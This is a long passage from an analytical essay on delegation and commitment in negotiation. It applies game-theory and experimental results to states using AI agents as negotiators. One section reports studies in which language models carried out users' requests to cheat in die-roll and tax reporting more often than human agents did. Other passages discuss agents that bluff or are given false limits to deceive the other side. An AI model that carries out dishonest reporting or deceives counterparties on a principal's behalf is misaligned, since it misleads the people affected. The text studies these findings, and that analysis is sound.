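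The main negative result, from Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), is that under two assumptions a hidden contract cannot serve as a commitment. The assumptions are that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows some contract exists that solves the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting it to work hard. The other side can't react to a contract it can't see, so the principal does best with an agent that responds well to whatever the other side is doing. The equilibrium outcomes are therefore the same with agents as without them. If the original game has only one equilibrium, sending an agent does not change the outcome.

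The gas-field offer has many equilibria, so Katz's result doesn't rule out a split at 60. A could also have planned to refuse anything below 60 when negotiating in person, but it would have given in once 40 was offered, whereas an agent can carry out the plan.

Katz also points out that his conditions typically won't hold. Terms that a principal writes for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk with the agent, may then commit the agent as a side effect. Similarly, a foreign ministry that worries about someone tricking its AI agent into concessions might give it a strict minimum purely as a safeguard. An opponent who knows about this worry can expect the minimum without seeing it.

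Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations in which hidden delegation benefits the principal even though it could have played the game itself. Whether delegation helps depends on how likely the other side is to observe the mandate, whether the game can repeat, and the type of delegation. In instructive delegation, the principal tells the agent exactly what to do. In incentive delegation, the principal lets the agent choose what to do and rewards it according to the results.

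Koçkesen and Ok go furthest in defending hidden mandates, under fairly demanding conditions. Only one party can hire an agent. The other can see whether it faces an agent, but not the contract's terms. Hiring has a small cost, and nobody can renegotiate the contract once the game starts. The game is finite, the players see every earlier move, and there is only one outcome if nobody believes threats that the other side wouldn't carry out.

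Under these conditions, the hiring party can get any equilibrium payoff of the original game that is at least as good as negotiating in person, provided that the other party responds sensibly at every step. In the gas-field example, if the agent costs less than one unit, A can get anything from 1 to 99 before paying for the agent, but the result doesn't indicate which payoff to expect.

In their second result, they narrow the possibilities by asking what the other party should infer from the agent's presence. In their example, a proposer with $6 can offer the responder either $1 or $5. The responder can hire a weak agent, who earns a fee by accepting any offer, or a tough one, who earns it only by rejecting $1 or accepting $5. Nobody should pay for the weak agent, because the responder could accept $1 in person and save the fee. A proposer who meets an agent should therefore conclude that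 it is tough, and offer $5. The proposer needs to be only 80 percent sure of this, because offering $5 leaves it with $1 either way, while offering $1 leaves it with $5 only if the agent is weak.

The argument depends on the proposer reasoning this way. If it instead sees an unexpected agent as a mistake, it can keep offering $1. Koçkesen and Ok think a mistake is implausible because hiring someone takes time and effort.

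An experiment in Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic Delegation* (2001) suggests the opposite. Responders who used agents on hidden terms got a smaller share, because proposers thought the agents would be more willing to accept tough offers. Koçkesen and Ok reply that the experiment doesn't test their theory, since the responders could not choose to play for themselves and had different contracts available. Their objection is fair, but the result should still worry a government that expects others to assume its secret agent is tough.

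This argument also applies less well to AI agents than to human ones. The inference from an agent's presence to its mandate works because hiring an agent is a deliberate expense with no other purpose. If a ministry uses a program because it is cheap, or because the ministry already uses it for everything else, the program's presence is very weak evidence about its mandate.

### When the other side sees the mandate imperfectly

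The other side may still have doubts about a government's mandate after seeing it. An intercepted cable could have been planted, and the program shown in a demonstration could be out of date. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error in observing the first move can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, use a game much like Bagwell's. A leading firm chooses an aggressive or a moderate output. A second firm gets a signal about that choice, which is sometimes wrong, and then either yields or holds firm. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

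| | Second firm yields | Second firm holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the signal is always right, the leader should be aggressive, because the second firm then yields and the leader gets 4.80, compared with 3.20 for being moderate. If the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time, a second firm that is certain the leader is aggressive treats a "moderate" signal as an error and yields anyway. The leader can then get 6.40 by being moderate, so the second firm's certainty can't hold in equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomising, the leader is moderate and the second firm doesn't yield.

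Bagwell's general result is that, as long as the second mover always has a single best reply, the equilibria in which neither side randomises are exactly the same as when both sides move at once. This holds even when the second mover's signal of the first move is almost perfect.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's result depends entirely on considering only equilibria without randomising. His game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomise, and it gives the leader nearly the full first-mover advantage when errors are rare. In Huck and Müller's version with 1 percent error, the leader is aggressive 99 percent of the time. The second firm always yields after an "aggressive" signal and yields 49 percent of the time after a "moderate" one. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.78, which is almost as much as it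 would get without error. With 10 percent error, the expected payoff is 4.60.

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. By the fifth round, 19 of the 20 leaders facing 1 percent error chose the aggressive output, as did 14 of the 20 facing 10 percent error. These results support van Damme and Hurkens's prediction. Theory alone doesn't show which prediction is right, because Schlag (2001) found that almost all of a wide variety of learning processes can lead players to the equilibrium with no first-mover advantage.

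A mandate that can be inspected may also have no effect if inspecting it takes effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that when the second mover must spend even a little to observe the first move, the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it could not observe the move at all. A party that is sure what it will find has no reason to look, and once it stops looking, the first mover can do something else. The result no longer holds if the players are somewhat less than fully rational. A state that has to assign engineers to inspect a rival's negotiating program is in a similar position, although the stakes in a treaty would usually justify the expense.

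In the gas-field example, error leaves every split from 99–1 to 1–99 possible, because each is an equilibrium when both sides move at once and so survives under Bagwell's result. A can show B a limit of 99 and still get nothing if B expects a limit of 1 and attributes the display to error. A can therefore gain more from a small chance that B gets real proof of the mandate than from a display that is almost always accurate but that B can dismiss.

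### When the principal can change its mind

Even a public mandate is useless if the principal will change it at the critical moment. Suppose A's agent openly refuses anything below 99, but A's minister can overrule it. If B offers 1, the agent refuses, but the minister accepts because 1 is better than 0. More generally, Koçkesen and Ok state that delegation has no commitment power if the principal and agent know the same things and can renegotiate at any time at no cost, whether or not the other side sees the contract.

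B's ultimatum has the same weakness. In the crisis example from the previous section, a state demanded 70 and left its opponent 30, which is what the opponent could expect from war. If the opponent refuses and the state can make another offer, the state may well concede 5 more to avoid fighting. An opponent that expects this will refuse the first demand.

Obstacles to renegotiation can preserve some commitment. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studies a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of the market. The contract calls for high output if the competitor enters, which would make entry unprofitable. Once the competitor has entered, though, the firm and its workers would both gain from cutting output. If they have the same information, they will agree to the cut, so the contract won't deter entry.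 But if one side has private information, it could gain by misrepresenting its situation. The two may then be unable to agree on the cut, which makes the threat of high output believable.

Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, examine a harder case, in which two principals announce their contracts publicly but can secretly renegotiate them before the agents act. Each agent has private information about itself. A public announcement can still have an effect, even though everybody knows the real contract may differ. Whether it does depends on how one agent's action changes what the other wants to do, and on whether the opponent's action directly helps or harms each principal. So in some kinds of negotiation a government could gain from publishing a mandate it remained free to change in private, but it could not count on this in general.

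A minister's ignorance can also protect a mandate from being changed. In *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009), the party to the contract who isn't at the table can't see what the other side has done. Suppose A's agent asks its minister for permission to accept 40. The minister doesn't know whether B has really offered only 40 or whether the agent just wants an easier job, and may therefore refuse. B expects this and offers more. This works in the paper's take-it-or-leave-it example but fails completely in another game it presents.

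Delay is another obstacle to renegotiation. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics model a seller whose intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its contract with the seller. Because the interruption takes time, delegation still partly commits the seller, who always gains from delegating when the players are patient enough.

The other side may prefer to deal directly with the agent's principal. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) models a president who decides in every round whether to negotiate herself or leave it to a diplomat. The diplomat knows how costly the agreement would be to carry out, but the president doesn't. The foreign side makes all the offers. It has to offer the president more than it would offer the diplomat, but the president accepts at once, while the diplomat may refuse because the cost is too high. In some equilibria, the foreign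 side therefore delays a serious offer in the hope that the president will step in. The president would do better if she could promise never to do so. The diplomat in this model is valuable for his knowledge and isn't especially tough, but a hawkish agent would give the other side even more reason to wait for the principal.

### Whether an AI agent binds a state more than an envoy does

The best argument that AI makes delegation more binding is that a state can let others test a program before the talks begin. A could give B an exact copy, and B could try every offer from 1 to 99 on it. An ambassador can't prove in advance that she would turn down 59. A could also run the program with no channel for new orders from ministers, whereas a human envoy can always call home for them.

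But B needs to know what the program will do during the talks, and a copy shows only what it did beforehand. A can replace the instructions in seconds, perhaps without leaving any trace that B could find. Replacing an ambassador takes longer, and people notice. Unlike a program, an envoy is also independent enough to object to new orders, resign or talk to the press, which makes it harder for a government to change course. In the models of renegotiation, the principal needs the agent's agreement to change the contract, but a government can rewrite a program's instructions by itself.

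AI also removes some of the obstacles that make a human agent's mandate hard to change. The delay that matters in Bester and Sákovics's model almost disappears. If the program sends its ministers a complete record of the talks, they know what B has offered. Not knowing this was what made it reasonable for them to refuse a request for a lower limit. A government could withhold the record from its ministers until the talks end, but this would work only if B believed it had done so.

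Readable instructions also don't make the system's behaviour fully predictable. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that early discussions imagined AI systems inspecting each other's source code, but systems built with current methods may be as opaque as human brains. An AI might secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself easy to inspect. Leskelä thinks humans could even be better at being credible than AI systems trained separately from one another, because humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to social life. B's diplomats may also have known A's envoy for twenty years and have a fair idea of when she is bluffing.

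So if a state only publishes its AI agent's program, the agent probably binds it less than an envoy with well-known views would. The agent could bind it more than the envoy if changing the program required the consent of people outside the government, or if B could verify which version was running. A later section covers technical and legal ways to arrange this.

The gas-field example gives a rough idea of how much B's doubts would cost. Suppose B thinks there is a probability $p$ that nobody can change the agent's limit $L$, and that otherwise A's minister will step in and accept 1. If B offers $L$, it keeps $100-L$ for certain. If it offers 1, it keeps 99 with probability $1-p$. B therefore meets the agent's limit only if

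$$100-L\ge 99(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad L\le 1+99p$$

A limit of 99 works only if B is about 99 percent sure that it is fixed. If B is 70 percent sure, the highest limit that works is 70, and an agent with a limit of 80 gets an offer of 1. Each percentage point of B's confidence is worth about one unit to A. So A could get up to 80 by sending an envoy who B is 80 percent sure is stubborn, but only 50 by using a program that B thinks has an even chance of being locked.

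## Missed agreements and false limits

In the earlier examples, each state knew what the other could get without a deal. State A could safely give its agent a limit of 80 because it knew State B could make only 20 alone. Governments usually have only a rough idea of these figures, so a tough agent may refuse every deal the other side could accept.

Suppose A can make 30 by drilling the gas field alone and knows only that B could make between 0 and 60, with every amount equally likely. Since 30 and 60 add up to less than 100, there is always a deal that both states prefer to drilling alone. A must set its agent's limit before the talks. The two agents then learn each other's limits and split the gain by Nash's rule.

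| A's limit | Agreement rate | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 50 |
| 40 | 100% | 55 |
| 53 | 78% | 57 |
| 70 | 50% | 54 |

A does best with a limit of about 53, even though 22 percent of talks then fail. The lost deals are less valuable. Successful talks leave the two states a combined 47 better off than if each drilled alone, while a deal in the failed talks would have left them only 17 better off.

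Taking the risk gains A very little here, since a limit of 40 brings it 55 and never fails. A government that cared even slightly about good relations would stop at 40. But greater uncertainty makes the risk more attractive. If B's limit could be anything up to 70, only a limit of 30 would be safe for A, and it would bring A 47.5 on average. A limit of 53 would raise that average to 53.3, but a third of the talks would fail.

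### Why states don't just disclose their limits

A would never lose a deal if it knew B's figure, but B can't prevent these failures just by disclosing it, because B has an incentive to misrepresent it. Fearon (1995) describes this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and Fearon asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to find it. His two main answers are that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, and that the sides can't trust each other to keep the settlement.

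In one of Fearon's examples, two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division can satisfy both. He argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds, so their disagreement must come from secrets, such as military plans or an ally's promises. If they shared those secrets, they would find a deal.

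In his model, state A takes as much of a disputed territory as it likes, and state B either accepts this or fights. A doesn't know how bad a war would be for B. The more A takes, the more it gains if B accepts, but the more likely B is to fight. Unless a war would be very bad for A, its best choice carries some risk of one.

Fearon then lets B announce beforehand what it would fight for. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, A takes the same amount whatever B says. If A took less after a fiercer announcement, B would always make the fiercest one, true or not, and A would learn nothing from it. (Fearon's proof covers equilibria in which A doesn't choose its demand at random.) German leaders could have asked Russia and Britain in 1914 whether they would fight if Austria attacked Serbia, but they would have had no reason to believe the answer. Similarly, B would claim that it could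 make 60 from the gas field alone, whether the truth was 60 or 5.

A statement can be informative if a state has to give something up or take a risk to make it. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making it politically damaging at home to back down. The signal must be one that a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to send. Actions that risk war easily meet this condition, so a state may run a real risk of war just to show that it is serious. In the gas talks, B could show that it has good wells by refusing to negotiate for a year, but both states would lose a year's revenue from the joint project. It would be cheaper for B to prove its figure without revealing it, which a later section covers.

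### Why no procedure finds every deal

When B's figure is at most 60, an easy procedure solves the problem. A mediator proposes 35 for A and 65 for B. Both governments accept because each gets more than it could alone, and neither has to disclose anything.

This works because everyone knows in advance that a deal exists. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar case in diplomacy. If two states agree on who would probably win a war, and the only secret is how much each would suffer, they can divide the territory in proportion to their military strength. Both prefer this to fighting, however much or little they would suffer. But if military strength is secret, strong states will insist on large shares and weak states will pretend to be strong. No procedure can guarantee peace in that case, even if the states could sign a binding treaty.

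The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose two parties each have a secret limit, and a deal might or might not be possible. If both take part voluntarily, each acts in its own interest, and no outsider subsidises the deal, then no procedure can produce a deal every time one is possible. This applies to rapid exchanges of offers between AI agents as well as to summits.

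*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a proof whose main idea needs little mathematics. Suppose B wants to run a pipeline through A's waters. This concession is worth $v$ to B and costs A $c$, and each state knows only its own number. A mediator asks both for their numbers. If $v$ is greater than $c$, the mediator approves the pipeline, charges B $c$ and pays A $v$.

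Both states now have a reason to be honest. What B pays depends only on A's report, so by lying B could only lose a pipeline it wanted or buy one that costs more than it is worth. The same reasoning applies to A. But the mediator pays out $v$ and collects only $c$, so on each deal it loses $v - c$, which is the whole gain from the deal. If both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average loss is one sixth, counting cases where no deal is made.

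The mediator can't recover this money by charging an entry fee. A state whose concession would cost it nearly 1 expects to gain almost nothing, so it would stay away rather than pay. The mediator can't charge such a state less than others because it doesn't know each state's cost. Ausubel and colleagues show that any other procedure that finds every deal and rewards honesty gives the parties the same expected payoffs as this one, apart from fixed fees, so switching to another such procedure can't remove the deficit.

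The theorem has conditions, and some may not hold between states. If the parties know each other's limits and are unsure only about how much the other dislikes delay, they can settle at once on a price between the limits. The theorem also assumes that the two secret numbers are unrelated, and efficient deals may be possible when they are correlated. The amounts A and B could each make from one gas field both depend on the price of gas, so the theorem probably overstates their problem somewhat.

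Agreement is harder still when one side has private information about what the deal is worth to both. Suppose A is selling B its rights to the field, and only A has done a geological survey. The rights are equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1 to A, and are worth 1.5 times as much to B, which has better equipment. A sale could benefit both, but any price B offers is too high on average. If B offers 0.6, for example, A accepts only when its survey shows a value of 0.6 or less, which is 0.3 on average. The rights are then worth only 0.45 to B on average. Ausubel and colleagues present a general result under which no procedure produces any trade here unless the rights are worth at least twice as much to B as to A.

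### How many deals bluffing costs

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a simple procedure that gives a rough idea of how large the problem is. In the pipeline example, $v$ and $c$ are again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A writes down the payment it demands and B writes down the payment it offers, and neither sees the other's figure first. If B's offer is at least as high as A's demand, B pays the midpoint between them and gets the pipeline. Otherwise there is no deal.

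If both states write down their true limits, they agree whenever $v$ is greater than $c$, which is half the time, and each gains 0.083 on average. But each state's figure affects the price, so neither wants to be honest. A can gain by asking for more than $c$, and B by offering less than $v$, which economists call shading.

In the most efficient equilibrium, they shade according to the following formulas:

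$$\text{A asks for } \tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac14 \qquad\qquad \text{B offers } \tfrac{2}{3}v+\tfrac1{12}$$

The offer meets the demand only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. For example, if the pipeline would cost A 0.3 and is worth 0.5 to B, A asks for 0.45 and B offers 0.42. They fail to agree, although a price of 0.4 would have left both better off.

With this much shading, the agreement rate drops from 50 to 28 percent. The states still keep 84 percent of the possible gain because they lose only the least valuable deals. No voluntary procedure without a subsidy would produce a larger average gain in this example.

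Now suppose that A can commit to a final price, as a state with a well-publicised and unchangeable AI agent might. If A names a price $p$, B accepts with probability $1-p$, so A chooses $p$ to maximise

$$(p-c)(1-p)$$

A's best asking price is $(1+c)/2$, where $c$ is what the pipeline would cost A. If that cost is 0.3, A asks for 0.65. The table compares this with the other cases, including one where A inflates its demand as much as is profitable and B naively offers its true limit.

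| Arrangement | Agreement rate | Share of possible gain kept | A's average gain | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states honest | 50% | 100% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| A shades, B honest | 33% | 89% | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| Both shade | 28% | 84% | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| A commits to a final price | 25% | 75% | 0.083 | 0.042 |

When both states would otherwise shade, committing raises A's average gain from 0.070 to 0.083, although A then reaches a deal only a quarter of the time. A state can therefore rationally choose an agent that reaches fewer agreements. A government that judged its negotiators by how many deals they signed would replace this agent with a worse one. But most of A's improvement comes at B's expense, and the two states' combined gain falls.

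Commitment only gets A back to the gain of 0.083 it would have had if both states had been honest. But honesty isn't stable, because A can raise its gain to 0.111 by shading if B is honest, and B can do the same if A is honest.

The sealed-offer procedure also requires more discipline than it appears to. Ausubel and colleagues note that in 7 out of 32 cases, both sides can tell from the two figures that a deal would have benefited them, but the rules forbid it. Human negotiators would be tempted to start again. If they expected to, they would choose different figures in the first place, and the 84 percent would no longer apply. An AI agent that can't reopen talks could keep to the rules, provided that its ministers don't reopen the talks themselves.

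People seem to shade roughly as the theory predicts. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), buyers and sellers each bargained for 50 rounds, and their offers matched Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium well. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* documents people who keep shading even when honesty would serve them at least as well, whatever the other side does. So some missed deals result from habit, and a better procedure might not prevent them.

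### When people bargain through delegates

In most of the models above, the party with the secret also does the bargaining. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, tested whether it matters who bargains. Face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory but often seems to break down in the real world, and they suggest that this is because real bargaining usually takes place between agents. In their experiment, agents bargained substantially less efficiently than principals did.

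This evidence suggests that a representative can cost both sides money even when no one is trying to be hawkish. It doesn't show that AI agents, which have no pay of their own to protect, would have the same problem. A later section covers AI agents' agreement rates.

Fershtman and Gneezy found that delegation can also help the side that uses it. As the previous section described, responders got less when they used agents on hidden terms. But proposers who sent a delegate to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer got a larger share, whether delegation was compulsory or optional.

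Commitment can't explain this, because the proposer wasn't using the delegate to commit to anything. Perhaps responders were less willing to punish an unfair offer when the person they faced hadn't decided to benefit from it. It isn't clear that an AI agent would get the same sympathy, since a foreign minister who receives an insulting offer from one knows which government sent it.

### Lying to one's own agent

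A government that wants to exaggerate its limit needs someone to state the false figure. An AI agent may refuse if its developer has trained it to be honest, but the government can get around this by lying to the agent. If A's ministry tells its agent that A could make 53 alone, when the true figure is 30, the agent can repeat the claim to B sincerely.

Giving the agent a false limit is different from ordering it to refuse anything under 53, because an agent can follow that order while knowing that the true figure is 30. If B asks whether A's government might accept less, an honest agent that knows the true figure would have to say yes or avoid the question, while an agent that has only the false figure would say no. The misinformed agent also has no reason to go back to its ministers and suggest that they accept 45.

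However, the agent's sincerity shouldn't persuade B. Even if B could prove that the agent isn't lying, B would learn only what A's ministry told the agent. Fearon's argument about announcements that any government can freely make then applies to the ministry. Every government would give its agent a high figure, so B would learn nothing from hearing one. If a false limit helps A, it does so mainly because the agent will refuse lower offers.

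*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes a setting where this is enough. Each user privately gives figures, such as costs, to a learning agent, a program that plays the same game many times and gradually moves towards whatever would have worked best so far. The agents then play each other. Since each agent uses these figures to maximise its user's payoff, one would expect users to do best by telling the truth.

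In one example, two firms sell the same product. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity they sell, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. The firms can report their true costs to their agents or lower ones:

| Reports | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth (1/2) | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| First firm reports 3/8, second tells the truth | 1/32 | 1/64 |
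| Both report 2/5, the equilibrium | 1/50 | 1/50 |

The first firm's lie makes its agent produce too much. The second firm's agent responds by cutting its output from 1/6 to 1/8, which raises the first firm's profit by more than the overproduction lowers it. The first firm earns about 12 percent more than it would by being honest. But the second firm has the same incentive to lie, and when both lie, each earns 28 percent less than if both had told the truth.

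The rival's agent learns from experience that the market is crowded, without ever seeing the false figure or having to believe it. So a hidden mandate can work here, although it couldn't in the previous section's single take-it-or-leave-it offer. But the agents need many rounds to learn, and states negotiate a border treaty only once. Electricity trade between two neighbouring countries, with new prices every hour, would be much closer to the model.

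Kolumbus and Nisan find that lying has different effects in other games. In games where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, each user can usually gain by being the only liar, but when both lie optimally, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. In another example, the false reports lead the agents to cooperate and both users end up better off. In related work on auctions, they find that users should be honest with their agents when the winner pays its own bid, but not when the winner pays the second-highest bid. This is the reverse of the usual advice to people who bid in person. A negotiating procedure that rewards governments for being honest with each other may therefore not reward them for being honest with their own agents.

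### Correcting an agent that is too soft

A government might also give its agent a false limit without wanting it to be hawkish. Suppose a developer has trained a model to value compromise, and A finds in testing that the agent usually settles for about 5 less than its stated limit. A could tell it 35 to get 30, and the agent would then behave as a faithful one should.

In a toy example from *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024), a user asks an AI to write an email and reports how much they care about humour and about professionalism. The AI has a built-in bias against humour. If it can write only a purely funny email or a purely professional one, it writes the funny one only when the reported weight on humour is above 0.8, on a scale where equal weights are about 0.71 each. A user who slightly prefers the funny email should therefore exaggerate how much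 they care about humour.

Suppose the AI can also write two mixed emails that the user doesn't know about, one professional and fairly funny, the other mediocre in both respects. A user whose true weight on humour is 0.79 would like the professional and fairly funny email best, and could get it by reporting 0.71. But if this user expects only the two extreme emails, they report a little over 0.8 and get the mediocre one.

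The risk is greater in diplomacy because agents are supposed to find trades that their governments haven't thought of. B might offer A cheap electricity if A accepts a smaller share of the gas. To judge this offer, A's agent needs to know how much gas revenue is worth to A. A false figure that works well when the states are only splitting 100 units can make the agent reject a much better package.

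### Leaving the lie to the agent

Many officials would rather not lie, even to a program. They can avoid it by telling the agent to get the best possible deal without asking how. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people behave very differently when they have this option.

In the first two of their four main studies, people saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each number they reported, with higher numbers earning more. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

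| How people made their reports | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were similar in both studies, which had 597 and 801 participants. People cheated more when they didn't have to ask for it explicitly. The 15 percent figure is a strict measure, since anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating. Still, the drop from 75 percent suggests that a vague goal makes dishonesty much easier to request than an explicit rule does. "Secure the best terms for our country" is a similarly vague goal, and it is a normal instruction to give a negotiator.

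The third study used written instructions, like those people give a modern AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. People asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other humans, but the machines were more likely to carry out requests for full cheating. In this study and a fourth about reporting taxable income, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of these requests, even though they lost money by refusing. The machines carried out about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task.

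Those models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. Neither task had an opponent who might detect the lie and retaliate. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the task, added at the end of the user's instructions, but a foreign ministry that wanted its agent to bluff would be unlikely to include one.

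If a model did refuse to bluff, the ministry could pick another. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose agents after seeing how those agents had reported past die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This is strategic delegation applied to honesty, so training one company's model to be truthful might mostly affect which company gets the contract.

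One side's toughness can also make the other more willing to deceive. In *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), Mell, Lucas and Gratch asked people which of 17 tactics they would let an AI negotiator use for them, including hiding one's real bottom line and exaggerating one's alternatives to a deal. Participants then spent up to ten minutes dividing 20 items with an AI agent and answered the same questions again. The analysis covered 225 people.

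People who had faced a tough agent became more willing to let their own agent deceive, although none of the agents in the experiment lied. Tough agents averaged 36.6 points and fair ones 32.1, while their human opponents averaged 24.7 against tough agents and 30.1 against fair ones. Whether the agent was polite or rude did not significantly affect the points or people's willingness to deceive. So a state that sends a tough but honest agent may do well in the first round of talks and face a less honest opponent in the second.

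### What a misinformed agent costs its own state

An agent with a false limit will refuse deals its state wanted. If A tells its agent that A could make 53 by drilling alone, when the true figure is 30, and B can't offer more than 45, the talks fail and A makes 30 instead of 45. A's ministers may not find out, because the agent has no reason to report an offer below its limit as a missed opportunity.

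The loss is larger if the agent also bluffs. In the pipeline example, suppose A's true cost is 0.3. A ministry that knows the equilibrium formula works out that it should ask for 0.45, so it tells its agent that the true cost is 0.45. If the agent passes the figure on, the result is the same as if the ministry had negotiated by itself. But if the agent is a skilled bargainer, it applies the same formula to 0.45 and asks for 0.55. B then has to value the pipeline at 0.7 or more for a deal, whereas a value of 0.55 would have been enough if the agent had asked for 0.45.

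| Who shades twice | Agreement rate | A's average gain | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 28% | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Only A | 19% | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| Both states | 7% | 0.026 | 0.026 |

A loses a third of its deals and gains less on average when it shades twice. If both states shade twice, they agree only 7 percent of the time. A government should therefore give its agent a shaded limit only if the agent doesn't bluff by itself.

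That is hard in a large bureaucracy. The energy ministry may add a margin to its estimate before sending it to the foreign ministry, which adds another before instructing the agent. Each official is being careful, but nobody knows the total margin. Whoever writes the final mandate would also need to know how much the AI agent adjusts its demands, and this could change whenever the developer updates the model.

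## How states choose human negotiators and tie their own hands

If hawkish agents are as useful as the theory suggests, states should already be picking tough human negotiators and limiting what they can concede. States do some of this, but much of the toughness that diplomats cite comes from parliaments and voters, who were not chosen for their effect on foreign talks. Governments often try to loosen the limits that parliaments and voters impose.

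### Negotiating abroad and at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international talks as a two-level game. Negotiators first work out a draft with each other, and then each takes it home to whoever can block it. That may be a senate, an army, or trade unions whose cooperation the deal needs. The people at home can only accept or reject the draft, because any amendment reopens the talks.

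A country's win-set is Putnam's term for the agreements that would pass at home. Suppose A and B both get nothing from the gas field if talks fail, and A's parliament will reject any share below 40. A's ministers might accept 10, but they bargain as if their limit were 40, and Nash's rule gives A 70 instead of 50. The Schelling conjecture in political science is that a hawkish legislature strengthens a negotiator in this way. Such a legislature meets two of the theory's premises better than a secret order would, because the other side can watch its debates and ministers can't overrule it.

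A smaller win-set also makes failure more likely. Before the Falklands war of 1982, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons. Putnam also distinguishes deliberately breaking a promise from involuntary defection, in which a government promises in good faith but can't get the deal ratified. Fear of involuntary defection can stop other states from signing.

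Oddly, the argument implies that a dictator who controls everything at home should be a weak bargainer, because nobody believes that domestic pressure prevents him from conceding. It also implies that a country might do best to send a clerk with no favours to offer and little influence at home. Putnam thinks this is one reason diplomats refuse to negotiate with someone of lower rank.

### When a hawkish legislature helps

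Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, find that, without elections, the conjecture holds only when the legislature is not too hawkish. A simple example shows why. Suppose a country's tariff is 20 percent and its president would prefer 8. A foreign government that wants no tariff at all makes a final offer, and everyone judges a tariff by its distance from their own favourite. The president alone would accept 0, which is closer to 8 than 20 is. A legislature with a veto changes the offer:

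| Tariff the legislature prefers | Lowest tariff it will ratify | Distance from the president's 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No legislature | 0 (the president accepts it) | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | 8 | 0 |
| 17 | 14 | 6 |
| 19 | 18 | 10 |

The president does best with a legislature that prefers a tariff of 14. A legislature that prefers 19 wins a large concession from the foreign government, but the president would prefer no legislature and a tariff of 0. Whether a constraint helps therefore depends on whose preferences are used to judge the outcome.

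Milner and Rosendorff then add an election, after which the executive can no longer predict exactly what the legislature will accept. As the executive and legislature become more divided, ratification fails more often, the expected deal becomes more protectionist, and the executive loses influence over the foreign country, which is close to the reverse of the conjecture.

Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, models the usual case, in which both negotiators have to satisfy someone at home. If one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither had a constraint, and the other gets a worse one. With incomplete information, the more constrained negotiator sometimes keeps this advantage, but the opposite can also happen, and in one equilibrium the two sides delay so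 long that both lose. The source of the constraint also matters. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, finds that an executive who answers to the whole nation, such as an elected president, benefits from being constrained.

These models mostly treat the legislature as a fixed barrier, so a legislature that prefers every possible deal to no deal should make no difference. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that legislators can also reject a good draft because they expect a better one next time. Once his model allows for this, the conjecture holds very widely, even where earlier models found no effect. The exceptions are extreme cases in which the negotiators are very impatient and the thing at stake is hard to divide. But the advantage depends on talks resuming after a rejection, and some rejected treaties are never renegotiated.

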